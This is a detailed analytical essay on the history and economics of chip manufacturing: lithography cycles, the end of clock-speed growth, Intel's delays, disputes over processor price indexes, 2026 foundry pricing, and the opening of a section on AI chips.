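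But Intel was at most a year behind the leading lithography from 1989 onwards, according to Aizcorbe and colleagues' dates, so it had little catching up to do. Catching up also can't explain why the leaders themselves sped up, or why Intel kept the two-year pace after 1997.

Moore gave a more general explanation in 2006. Chipmakers at first followed the three-year pattern without analysing it, but once they recognised it, he wrote, they began to shift to two years "to get a bit ahead of the competition". A company with smaller transistors has lower costs and faster products, so its rivals have to follow. Moore's law becomes partly self-fulfilling because every company invests expecting the others to keep up.

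This would also explain how the roadmap could have sped up the cycle while forecasting the old three-year one, since every company could see in the published schedule the date it had to beat. But Moore was writing a decade later, and in the earlier interview he had described staying on the three-year schedule as "putting the track ahead of the train". Companies also wanted to beat their competitors before 1993, so that desire can't explain the timing unless a faster pace had also become technically possible.

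At the National Research Council symposium, Randall Isaac of IBM described what had made the shift possible. Lithography machines had switched to deep ultraviolet light, whose shorter wavelength can print finer lines, along with other improvements such as more sensitive coatings and new ways of angling the light. Introducing all of these together was much less difficult than the industry had expected. Isaac thought the surge could not last, because the next wavelengths were already proving harder.

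The most likely explanation combines Isaac's account with Moore's. Lithography unexpectedly allowed larger steps, which fits the lithography dates, and competition pushed companies to take them as soon as they could. The roadmap probably helped suppliers coordinate, but there is little evidence that it started the change.

### Did computers speed up the factories?

In his 2020 paper, Flamm suggests a feedback loop. Computer makers were the chip industry's largest customers, and "cheaper computing hardware meant cheaper modeling and engineering", which helped to reduce the cost of the next chips. He presents this as part of how the industry worked, but does not estimate the size of the effect or connect it to the change in the 1990s.

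The best example is optical proximity correction, one of the improvements on Isaac's list. Light spreads when it passes through a mask with very fine patterns, so corners come out rounded and lines come out too short. Engineers use software to calculate these distortions and change the shapes on the mask to compensate. A chip has millions of shapes, so engineers couldn't do this by hand, and faster computers make it practical for larger chips.

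The effect of such techniques appears in the standard formula for the finest line that a lithography machine can print:

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The number *k* covers everything else, including the coating, the angle of the light and corrections to the mask. Spencer told the National Research Council workshop that engineers had changed *k* by a factor of two since 1995. Halving *k* without changing the wavelength gives two generations of shrinkage, since two shrinks of 30% leave 49% of the original size.

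Engineers apparently made much of this progress by trying things on real wafers. Spencer said that nobody knew what determined *k*, and that in lithography "empiricism has won out". The progress would be strong evidence for Flamm's loop if it had come mainly from simulation. Software did help, but none of these sources separates its contribution from that of better coatings and optics.

Models also helped engineers identify improvements long before they could manufacture them. The interviewer in Semiconductor Digest mentioned an Intel engineer's model of how much copper wiring would reduce signal delays compared with aluminium. Moore replied that copper was "an intractable material", and that the industry had tried for years to make thin copper films that conducted well. By about 2000 IBM had a processor with seven layers of copper wiring.

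A few specific inventions explain the timing of the shift better than a general benefit from cheaper computing does. Computers improved enormously between 1969 and 1993, yet features took slightly longer to shrink by 30% in the second half of that period than in the first. Comparing memory with processors doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because both kinds of chip depend on the same lithography and would gain equally from better lithography software.

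Effort is also hard to assess. Spencer said the shorter cycle put great pressure on equipment suppliers, and Moore noted in 2006 that capital costs were rising faster than the industry's revenue. The savings Irwin and Klenow found were among chipmakers, while much of the new work fell to their suppliers.

A strong feedback loop should also have kept shortening the cycle. Engineers had far more computing power in 2005 than in 1995, but features were not shrinking any faster. Intel stayed at roughly two years per generation until 2014 and never reached a shorter cycle.

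## The end of rising clock speeds after 2004

Clock rates grew almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003 and have grown less than 2% a year since, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the opening chapter of the sixth edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*. Single-processor speed kept improving, but by about 20% a year instead of 52%, and later by less. Manufacturers still introduced new chip generations every two years, so transistor counts and processor speed, which many people had treated as a single law, grew at very different rates.

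### Why the clocks stopped

A processor turns almost all the power it uses into heat. In slides for a 2020 talk, Hennessy (2020) writes the power needed for switching as:

power = frequency × C × V²

Here C is the capacitance, or the charge a circuit has to move for each volt, and V is the voltage. Under Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by 30% cuts its capacitance and the voltage it needs by 30% each, and lets it switch about 1.4 times as often. It then uses 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7² of the old power, or about half. Since it also takes up half the area, each square millimetre of silicon gives off no more heat than before, even with a faster clock.

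The rule fails if the voltage can't fall. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to stay well above it. Engineers can lower the threshold, but then the transistor leaks current when it should be off. A post on the mailing list classiccmp (2018) explains that insulating layers had become so thin that leakage mattered, while voltages were already close to the threshold. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by 30% and running the clock 1.4 times as fast doubles the heat from each square millimetre. If the clock speed also stays fixed, the heat still rises by about 40%.

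Sources date the failure of Dennard scaling differently. Clock rates stalled around 2003–2004, but Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, write that Dennard scaling slowed significantly only in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012. Clock rates probably stalled first because processors were getting hotter even while the rule roughly held. Designers had raised clock rates much faster than better transistors alone would have allowed, and the extra switching produced more heat. The National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) shows power per chip growing exponentially for years before it levelled off along with clock rates. By then, more power would have required expensive cooling. Flamm notes that IBM paid for such cooling in its mainframes and reached 5.5 GHz in 2012, but that its next processors ran more slowly.

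In May 2004 Intel cancelled its latest single-core project to concentrate on chips with several processors, or cores (Preshing, *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, 2012). The designs that followed had slower clocks but did more in each cycle. In Preshing's data, a Pentium 4 from February 2004 ran at 3,200 MHz and a Core 2 Duo from July 2006 ran at 1,867 MHz. The Core 2 Duo was still 41% faster on single-core tests because it did about 2.4 times as much work per cycle.

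Transistors kept shrinking after 2004, and Intel introduced five more generations between 2006 and 2014. According to Intel's own figures, which Flamm reproduces, about 15 times as many transistors fit into the same area in 2014 as in 2004. Single-processor performance grew about fivefold over the same ten years.

### How much growth slowed

The table compares four analyses of SPEC integer scores, which measure performance on tasks such as compiling programs and compressing video. Preshing, Shape of Code and the textbook converted scores from different editions of the benchmark to a common scale, while Flamm analysed each edition separately.

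| Analysis | Processors | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamm | Intel desktop | 1995–2000 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| | | 2000–2004 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| | | 2005–2016 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Textbook, sixth edition | Fastest each year | 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| | | 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| | | 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Preshing | Mainstream | 1996–2004 | 52% | 1.7 years |
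| | | 2004–2012 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Shape of Code | All desktop-class | 1995 edition | 26% | 3.0 years |
| | | 2000 edition | 14% | 5.2 years |
| | | 2007 edition | 14% | 5.3 years |
| | | 2017 edition | 10.5% | 6.9 years |

The first three analyses divide the years differently, which makes them seem to disagree more than they do. From 2005 to 2016, the textbook's falling rates and Flamm's steady 17% a year both compound to a 5.6-fold gain. From 2004 to 2012, the textbook's rates give a 4.8-fold gain, and Preshing found a 4.6-fold gain. Such close agreement is partly luck, since Preshing drew his line by eye through the scores of popular processors.

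Shape of Code's rates are lower because they describe typical computers rather than the fastest ones. At 14% a year, performance would have grown only about fourfold from 2005 to 2016. The gap between the two groups can widen over time.

The main disagreement is about when growth slowed. Flamm found almost no further slowdown after 2012, while the textbook's growth rate halves in 2011. One possible reason is automatic parallelization, in which a compiler splits a program among several cores without the programmer's help. SPEC allows this in its single-processor test, and according to the textbook, the fastest results since 2007 have used it. Some of the 23% growth before 2011 may therefore have come from extra cores.

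Preshing tried to remove the effect of automatic parallelization. He couldn't discard every result that used it, because that would have left none for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7. Instead he dropped the six test programs that seemed to benefit most and averaged the others. Keeping those six would have raised most scores on the 2006 edition by up to 25%. Even if that whole increase had counted as growth since 2004, the annual rate would have been 24% instead of 21%.

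Flamm's second slowdown also coincides with a change of benchmark. Performance on the benchmark's 2000 edition kept growing at an almost unchanged rate of about a third a year through 2007, well after clock rates had stalled. The 17% figure comes from the 2006 edition, so part of the fall from 33% to 17% may reflect different test programs. Stalled clocks can't have caused his first slowdown, around 2000, because Intel was still raising clock rates very quickly. The Pentium 4's long pipeline gave it a faster clock but reduced the work it did per cycle.

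Some people in the industry thought progress had almost ended by 2012. Preshing cites Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had predicted growth of 19% a year and later put it closer to 5%. The SPEC results contradict this for Intel, although Preshing found them less favourable when he excluded Intel's processors. AMD, Intel's main rival, was designing its processors for programs that could use many cores.

### A partial recovery after 2018

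Hennessy and Patterson labelled the last period in their textbook "End of the Line" and expected improvements of only a few percent a year without new kinds of processor. Their figure of 3.5% a year covers only three years, when Intel was still using the manufacturing generation it had introduced in 2014. The figure probably reflects Intel's manufacturing trouble more than a limit on processor design.

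Later evidence comes mostly from Geekbench, a commercial benchmark that scores a single core and the whole chip separately. Two personal compilations, *cpu performance end 2024* and *cpu performance end 2025*, list Geekbench 6 scores for Intel and Apple chips, and Notebookcheck lists them for AMD chips. *Apple M1 to M6 benchmarks* (bpetrynski, 2026) compares Apple's computer chips on Geekbench 7. The annual rates below are calculated from these scores and the chips' release dates.

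| Chips compared | Years | Single-core gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-8700 to Apple M5 | 2017–2025 | 2.8-fold | 14% |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1800X to Ryzen 9 9950X | 2017–2024 | 2.9-fold | 16% |
| Apple A11 to A14 (phones) | 2017–2020 | 1.9-fold | 24% |
| Apple A14 to A19 (phones) | 2020–2025 | 1.8-fold | 13% |
| Apple M1 to M6 | 2020–2026 | 1.8-fold | 11% |

Growth recovered after 2018, but only to roughly the rate of 2011–2015. Shape of Code's growth rate of 10.5% for the 2017 edition of SPEC supports this for ordinary computers. On Cinebench, another benchmark, Apple's M6 is almost twice as fast as the M1, an improvement of 12% a year. None of these rates is close to 52%. Apple's phone chips improved fastest while they were catching up with desktop processors, and then their growth rate fell by almost half.

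Apple was in the lead by 2026. *Erste Benchmarks zu «A20 Pro», «M6» und «M5 Ultra» aufgetaucht* (Rechsteiner, 2026) gives the first M6 result on Geekbench 7 as 4,071, while AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D and Intel's Core Ultra 9 285K scored just over 3,000. The M6 was 10 to 12% faster than the previous year's M5.

The i7-8700 and the M5 both reach 4.6 GHz, so the 2.8-fold difference between them comes entirely from extra work per cycle. AMD's desktop chips have topped out at 5.7 GHz since 2022 (TechPowerUp, *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*). Intel's next desktop chips would reach up to 5.5 GHz, according to leaked specifications (Haslam, 2026, *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed*), which is less than twice the speed of the fastest Pentium 4 of 2003. At the old growth rate of almost 40% a year, clock speeds would have doubled about every two years.

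AMD says that its new Zen 6c core does 27% more work per cycle than the Zen 5 of 2024, or about 20% more in ordinary programs. The 20% gain works out to about 10% a year, in line with Apple's recent gains. But AMD compared the two designs with 16 cores active instead of the standard one. Rißka observes in *AMD Zen 6* that companies usually abandon the standard comparison only when another makes them look better.

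Faster memory seems to have produced some of these gains. The Shape of Code blog post *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) analysed 9,161 results from the 2017 edition of SPEC, almost all from server processors. In the fitted model, a 2.8-fold increase in clock speed, from the slowest to the fastest, raises performance by only about 22%. A similar increase in memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, doubles it. This probably overstates the role of memory, because newer processors come with newer memory and the model groups processors by brand rather than by year, so the bandwidth figure also includes improvements in the processors themselves. Derek Jones, who writes the blog, suspects that larger caches account for most of the gain.

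### What several cores restored

Designers could have kept using extra transistors to improve single cores, but many ways of doing so wasted power. Hennessy and Patterson describe a core with a 15-stage pipeline that starts four instructions per cycle, so up to 60 are in progress at once. About 15 of them are branches, where the program may go one way or another. The processor has to guess the outcome of each branch and discard its work if it guesses wrong. To waste effort only 10% of the time, it must guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time (0.993^15 ≈ 0.90), and few programs are that predictable. An Intel Core i7 wasted an average of 19% of instructions in SPEC's integer programs.

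Two cores running at a moderate clock rate use power more efficiently than one running very fast, provided that the program can use both. If the number of cores had doubled with every two-year generation, programs whose work divides perfectly among cores would have sped up by 41% a year, not far below the 52% of the 1990s. Servers that handle many separate requests and programs that render images come close to this ideal because their tasks hardly need to communicate.

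Most programs have some part that can't be divided. Amdahl's law, a rule from the 1960s, gives the effect of that part. If a fraction *s* of the running time on one core has to stay on one core, then *n* cores speed up the program by a factor of:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

When *s* is 10%, four cores make the program 3.1 times as fast and 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast, but no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. When *s* is 1%, the formula gives a 39-fold speedup on 64 cores. Hennessy and Patterson read a speedup of about 35 from their chart and conclude that 45% of the energy is wasted, because idle cores still use power.

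Programmers also had to do more work to make their programs faster. Rising clock speeds had sped up old programs without any changes, but a program gained nothing from a second core until someone divided it into parts that could run at the same time. Flamm points out that this work was expensive. In the studies he cites, the quality-adjusted price of packaged software fell by only 6 to 20% a year, much more slowly than the price of processors.

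Heat also limited the number of cores that could run together. At a fixed voltage and clock rate, a chip filled with smaller cores gives off about 40% more heat with each generation. Chips therefore slow their clocks or switch off idle cores, and engineers call the unpowered part of the chip "dark silicon". Flamm cites a projection that dark silicon would cover up to half of a chip by 2018.

Adding cores can bring only a modest benefit on an ordinary computer. From Apple's M1 to its M6, the number of cores rose from 8 to 12, and the score for the whole chip rose 2.6-fold, or 17% a year, compared with 11% a year for a single core.

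### Better tools and slower growth

Growth in processor speed slowed while design tools and the computers that ran them kept improving. Engineers in 2016 had many more cores than in 2005, each about five times as fast. They could use the extra cores well because checking a processor involves thousands of separate simulations, so the computing power available for design grew faster than the speed of any one processor. If that computing power had determined the rate of improvement, processor speed should have accelerated.

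Clock speed growth slowed while transistor counts kept rising, which also suggests a physical limit. The same engineers designed these chips with the same tools, so a failure of the tools should have affected transistor counts too. Comparing processors with memory doesn't help much to identify the cause, because a memory chip switches few of its cells at a time and heat restricts it far less.

Lower spending did not cause the slowdown either. Flamm cites estimates by the research firm Gartner that the cost of designing an advanced system chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014. This rules out a simple lack of effort, but it doesn't show that the tools were getting worse, because the chips had become more complicated. The recovery after 2018 is also weak evidence of a feedback loop, since it only returned growth to an earlier, fairly low rate.

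Growth would plausibly have fallen further without the tools, because almost all the improvement since 2004 has come from design, compilers and memory instead of faster clocks. For the fastest processors, work per cycle grew by about 9% a year from 1986 to 2003. In Preshing's data for mainstream chips, it grew by about 13% a year between the Core 2 Duo of 2006 and a Pentium of 2011. Designers seem to have found more ways to increase work per cycle once they could no longer rely on faster clocks.

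Extra transistors explain part of that gain. Danowitz and colleagues found that doubling a processor's transistors made it about 29% faster at a fixed gate speed, or about 14% a year if the number doubles every two years. But many of the new transistors went into additional cores, so each core received fewer than this calculation assumes. Designers may therefore have got more speed from each transistor than before. Better software for simulating and checking complicated cores probably helped, but the benchmark results can't separate its effect from those of new design ideas, better compilers or faster memory.

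## Slower and costlier chip generations since 2012

Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stalled in 2004. But from about 2012 each new chip generation cost more to develop and usually saved less money, and after 2014 generations also took longer to arrive. Intel introduced its 22-nanometre generation in 2012 and its 14-nanometre generation in 2014, then needed more than five years for the next one. The decline in computing prices seemed to slow even more sharply, although economists disagree about how much of that slowdown was real.

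### The end of Intel's two-year schedule

From 2007 Intel marketed its schedule as "tick-tock". One year it moved an existing processor design to a new chip generation (the tick), and the next year it introduced a new design on the same generation (the tock). Intel expected to follow its 14-nanometre chips with 10-nanometre ones in 2017, but according to Flamm, manufacturing problems delayed volume production until late 2019. Intel had already acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its 2016 annual report.

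Part of this delay was specific to Intel. By early 2017 TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures other companies' chip designs), was producing chips for Apple on a process it called 10 nanometres, though many in the industry considered it only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14. But other companies were slowing down too. The graphics chip designers Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation and stayed at 28 nanometres for five years. In 2018 the foundry GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process because most of its customers had no plans to use it, which left only Intel, Samsung and TSMC working on processes below 10 nanometres.

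The joint roadmap that had coordinated suppliers since the 1990s also ended, with a final edition in 2016, after Intel and others reportedly withdrew around 2012. Weaker coordination may have contributed to the delays, but a shared schedule was also less useful once so few companies could afford to follow it.

Longer gaps between chip generations and smaller savings from each generation compound to slow the rate at which the cost of a transistor falls each year. In slides from 2017, Flamm calculated this rate for different combinations of the two.

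| Fall in cost per generation | Two-year cycle | Three-year cycle | Four-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% a year | 21% | 16% |
| 30% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| 20% | 11% | 7% | 5% |

Flamm thought that each new generation might by then be cutting the cost of a transistor by only 20%. With four years between generations, that cost would take about 12 years to halve, compared with two years on the classic schedule.

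### Cheaper transistors for Intel, but not for everyone

Intel told its shareholders in 2015 that its transistors were still getting cheaper as fast as ever. According to the figures it presented, which Flamm reproduces, the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose by 5 to 8% a year between 2002 and 2012, and by 14% a year from 2012 to 2014. One reason was that the industry never introduced 450-millimetre wafers, which Intel had expected to adopt at the 22-nanometre generation to offset the increase. By 2012, processing a square millimetre of silicon cost Intel almost twice as much as in 2002, but a transistor took up only 9% as much area, so it cost 18% as much.

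Three years earlier, Intel had shown its shareholders a different history of its cost per transistor. The table gives the yearly fall in each version, which Flamm calculated using the dates when Intel's first chips of each generation went on sale.

| Generations (nanometres) | Years | 2012 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 65 | 2004–2006 | 30% | 16% |
| 65 to 45 | 2006–2007 | 28% | 18% |
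| 45 to 32 | 2007–2010 | 18% | 14% |
| 32 to 22 | 2010–2012 | 18% | 13% |
| 22 to 14 | 2012–2014 | | 19% |

Intel's 2012 figures show a clear slowdown in cost declines after 2007. Its 2015 figures show smaller declines for the earlier years, so the latest decline looks like an acceleration. Flamm thinks Intel probably switched from measuring the density of real chips to using a theoretical density, which leaves out the extra space needed for wiring. That could make the newest generation look better, but it doesn't explain why the earlier declines are smaller in the 2015 figures, since leaving out wiring should make those look larger too. The 2015 figures also show transistors shrinking by exactly 38% in each of five generations, which suggests that Intel drew a trend instead of reporting measurements.

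Even if the 2015 figures are right, the delay to the 10-nanometre generation cancelled much of the benefit. Intel forecast that its transistors would get 21% cheaper each year between 2014 and 2017. If the same saving took until late 2019, the annual saving was under 10%.

By contrast, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which bought their chips from foundries, all complained publicly that their costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Between 2012 and 2016, industry analysts often published charts in which the cost per transistor rose once chips went below 28 nanometres. GlobalFoundries published a more favourable chart. Flamm argues that both can be right, because GlobalFoundries probably counted only the cost of processing wafers, while the analysts probably included the customer's costs for designing the chip and making the masks used to print it.

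Those one-time costs had risen sharply. A set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130-nanometre generation of 2001 and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. Spread over a fairly large order of 5,000 wafers, one set adds about $90 to $140 per wafer at 130 nanometres and $2,000 to $3,600 at 14 nanometres. Processing a 14-nanometre wafer costs roughly $6,000 to $10,000, so a company that needs only 500 wafers pays more for masks than for processing.

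Designing a chip cost even more. Gartner estimated the cost for an advanced system chip at under $30 million in 2004, $170 million in 2010 and $270 million in 2014. A $270 million design adds $270 to each chip's cost if the company sells a million chips, but less than a dollar if it sells 300 million. Intel sold at least 300 million processors a year, based on a small number of designs. It could also make scores of models from one set of masks by switching off cores or other features after manufacture.

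Scale probably explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Samsung was one of the world's largest manufacturers, yet its head of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising. Foundries also charge a profit margin, which Intel did not have to pay when it made its own chips.

For products with modest sales, older chip generations became the cheaper choice. Manufacturers began adding capacity for 200-millimetre wafers, which leading factories had started to replace around 2002. Flamm calls this unprecedented. Previously, almost all chips had eventually moved to newer processes, so each advance had made most of them cheaper.

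### The dispute over processor prices

According to the official US index, the price of personal computer processors fell by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and only 8% in 2008–2013. The price of a fixed amount of computing halves in 13 months at the first rate and in more than eight years at the last. Bloomberg View's *Breaking Moore's Law?* (2015) reported the index figures along with an argument that they were wrong.

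The Bureau of Labor Statistics built the index by tracking each processor's list price over time. This method can capture quality improvements if an old model's price drops when a better one arrives, because the size of the drop reflects the value of the improvement. But Intel largely stopped cutting the prices of old models. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that every desktop processor Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 became cheaper within a year, compared with about 20% of those introduced after 2009.

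Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give an example of what the old method misses. Intel introduced the i5-6400 at $182 in 2015 and replaced it in 2017 with the i5-7400, which had an 11% higher base clock rate, at the same price. Buyers got a better processor for their money, but an index that only follows existing models would show no decline, because neither model's price changed.

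Byrne and colleagues used only prices from each processor's first year on sale, because Intel might have been giving large customers secret discounts on older models. They also adjusted for quality with SPEC scores instead of technical features such as clock rate, since clock rates had stalled while performance kept improving. They estimated that prices fell by 42% a year in 2009–2013, as fast as in 2000–2004, while the official index fell by 6% a year in 2009–2013.

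Flamm replies that a processor's benchmark score leaves out features that affect its price. To show how much this can matter, he simulated a market in which the price of an unchanged chip fell by $10. A calculation that adjusted only for speed put the fall at $75.

Sawyer and So (2018), two economists then at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, tested this with real processors in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*. They first reproduced the fast decline and then adjusted for more features. They point to three Intel processors that had almost the same single-core SPEC score (73, 71 and 72) but sold for $117, $339 and $999. The more expensive ones had more cores and more cache, which barely affect the single-core score. The table shows the yearly fall in price under three of their calculations, all using prices from the first year on sale.

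| Adjusted for | 2009–10 | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-core score | 44% | 66% | 38% | 23% | 45% |
| Score with all cores running | 24% | 51% | 27% | 11% | 30% |
| Both scores and seven features | 12% | 10% | 12% | 1% | 9% |

The first calculation gives such a rapid decline because it places a very high value on speed. In Sawyer and So's estimates, a processor with a 10% higher single-core score cost about 32% more. If scores improve by 17% a year, the rate Flamm found for Intel after 2004, and list prices stay the same, the quality-adjusted price falls 37% a year. But faster processors also tended to have more cores and cache, so part of the 32% probably paid for those. Sawyer and So tried all 512 combinations of their nine measures, and the single-core score alone gave the fastest fall.

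The calculation with nine measures implausibly implies that, of two processors with otherwise the same features, the one with the higher single-core score should be cheaper. Flamm's simulation shows that such results can arise when features overlap, without distorting the price trend. But the trend is reliable only if the features capture most of the improvement, and Byrne and colleagues object that clock rates and core counts don't measure whether a new design does more work per cycle.

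Flamm's own index probably understates the decline for a related reason. He estimates that prices fell by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, but his method allows each processor design to have its own price level. When Intel introduces a better design at the old price, the method therefore doesn't count the improvement as a fall in price.

A simpler comparison gives a result between these estimates. Adams and Sawyer report the average score of Intel's processors on PassMark, a benchmark that uses all the cores, within fixed price bands. For processors that cost $200 to $299, the average rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. Performance at roughly the same price therefore grew by 11 or 12% a year, so the price of a given amount of performance fell by about 10% a year. Sawyer and So's preferred methods, which combine PassMark scores with whichever features best predict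 prices, give a decline of about 11% a year for 2009–2017.

The official index therefore missed some of the improvement after 2009, but the slowdown was real. At a decline of 10% a year, prices take six or seven years to halve, whereas in the late 1990s they halved in about eight months. Even Sawyer and So's version of the method that Byrne and colleagues prefer shows the decline slowing to 23% by 2012–2013. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since adopted a compromise that adjusts desktop processor prices for both a performance score and a changing selection of features.

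All these estimates rely on Intel's list prices, so secret discounts could affect them. Flamm checked by comparing list prices with what internet shops charged for 163 processors between 2000 and 2010, and found no sign that the two diverged after 2006. But the kind of boxed processors that shops sell make up only about a fifth of Intel's sales, and his data end just as Intel's list prices became almost fixed. Intel also set out to raise its profit margins after 2010, when AMD was a weak competitor, so prices may have fallen more slowly than the technology improved.

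### Memory prices stop falling

Price declines slowed even more abruptly for memory than for processors. Bank of Korea export price figures, reported by Flamm, show that DRAM prices fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year from 2011 to 2016. The decline in prices for flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, slowed from 27% a year to 13%.

DRAM was still getting cheaper to make during those five years. Flamm calculated from presentations by the memory maker Micron that the company's cost per gigabit fell by about 30% a year before 2012, 15 to 20% a year in 2013–2015 and 10 to 15% a year in 2015–2017. Prices stopped following costs, probably because there was less competition. By 2011 Samsung, Hynix and Micron together had 80 to 90% of the market. As in the 1990s, there was a real change in manufacturing, but prices made it look larger than it was.

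Flash makers found another way to make memory cheaper besides shrinking transistors. Micron decided that 16 nanometres would be its last generation of ordinary flash and began using existing manufacturing processes to stack memory cells in layers, which fits more bits into the same area.

### Manufacturing in 2026

TSMC now leads the industry. 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* cites an estimate that TSMC received 73% of the world's foundry revenue in early 2026. Even Intel, which makes chips on its own newest process, 18A, is buying more TSMC wafers for its next desktop processors.

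A wafer made on N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, reportedly costs at least $30,000, 10 to 20% more than one made on the previous generation, N3. If N2 doubled transistor density, as new generations used to, each transistor would still be at least 40% cheaper. But recent density gains have been much smaller. In *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, Zhang (2022) argued that density already took more than three years to double, and that transistor counts understate the slowdown because companies put several chips in one package.

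TSMC's next processes continue this pattern. A16, due to enter volume production at the end of 2026, is essentially N2P, an improved version of N2, with the power wires moved to the back of the wafer to leave more room for signals on the front. 李 reports in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* that the change raises transistor density by only 8 to 10% and cuts power use by 15 to 20% at the same speed. The power saving mainly benefits large chips that use a lot of electricity.

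The next full generation, A14, is on schedule for trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026). *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (IT之家, 2026) reports that TSMC is targeting speeds up to 14% higher than N2P's at the same power, and 48 megabits of on-chip memory per square millimetre, 1.28 times as much as N2P.

If on-chip memory density rises 28% per generation, it takes almost three generations to double. That is between five and six years even if a new generation arrives every two years. If A14 wafers were to cost 20% more than N2P wafers, each bit of on-chip memory would be only about 6% cheaper. Caches take up a large part of many processors, so this small saving limits how much cheaper the whole chip can get.

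Many customers don't plan to use every new process. Most of them are expected to stay on N2P, then move to a final version of the 2-nanometre family in 2028, and later to A14. That final version is about 4% faster than N2P at the same power, but it works with existing designs, so customers can avoid much of the cost of redesigning their chips.

Wafers are also becoming more expensive within each generation. TSMC raised some N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026, and Samsung raised prices for its 4- and 5-nanometre processes by 10 to 15% in July. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise prices for its advanced processes by 5 to 10% in 2027, with a further 10 to 15% for customers who want more capacity than they first ordered. By November, chip designers were hearing of increases from 10% to more than 20% across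 the industry, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

Rising costs explain some of these increases. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) lists the costs of materials, equipment and TSMC's new factories overseas. But demand for AI and server chips has also left factories short of capacity, and the research firm TrendForce expects prices to rise most for 200-millimetre wafers, which use old technology. The difficulty of making smaller transistors can't explain the increases for those wafers, so wafer prices in 2026 are a poor measure of technical progress.

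### Were design tools to blame?

As with clock speeds, chip generations slowed down while design software and the computers that ran it kept improving, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to have caused the slowdown.

The software may still have been too weak to make full use of each generation. Intel's transistors shrank by 38% per generation instead of 50%, mainly because processors needed more complicated wiring. Density therefore rose 1.6-fold per generation, the same figure that Kahng and colleagues found for leading processors after 2007. Better layout tools might have closed some of this gap. But in Intel's figures the gap already existed in 2004, when new generations still arrived every two years, and it disappeared at 14 nanometres, just before the long delay. Weak software therefore can't explain why progress slowed when it did, although the 14-nanometre figure is doubtful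 because Intel changed its method.

Memory gives stronger evidence against design as the main cause. DRAM needs little design work, yet Micron's costs began to fall more slowly in the same years that Intel and the foundries ran into trouble. Memory and logic chips both depend on manufacturing equipment, which was becoming harder to improve. Intel needed twice as many processing steps at 22 nanometres as at 90. Printing a single pattern could take several masks, along with software that modelled how light passes through the lenses. The software made these patterns possible to print, but the extra masks and steps made them more expensive.

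Companies kept investing, so it is hard to blame the slowdown on a lack of money. From 2004 to 2014 the cost of designing an advanced chip rose at least ninefold, while the number of transistors that fit into the same area rose about 15-fold, according to Intel's figures. For a chip of constant size, the design cost per transistor would have fallen by about 40%, so designers and their tools were still becoming more productive, though more slowly than transistor counts were growing. TSMC expects to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and analysts forecast $80 billion for 2027, though some of this pays for more capacity instead of better technology.

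TSMC's published plans, which run to 2029, show no return to doubling transistor density every two years. A speedup could still come unexpectedly, as it did in the 1990s, but most chip generations after 2014 have arrived late or brought smaller gains than the ones before them.

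## AI chips, 2012–2026: rapid gains while transistor progress slowed

Between 2012 and 2024 the peak speed of Nvidia's best AI chip rose about 5,000-fold, even as new chip generations arrived more slowly and cost more. Most of Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to draw images. AI models mainly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands at once and avoid the shortage of parallel work that held back ordinary processors.

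Much of the apparent new acceleration in AI chips came from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. Better manufacturing directly contributed only about a factor of three.

### Growth per chip, per dollar and per watt

Analysts usually rate AI chips by how many arithmetic operations they can perform per second. The rating depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits and a 16-bit one about three, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values.

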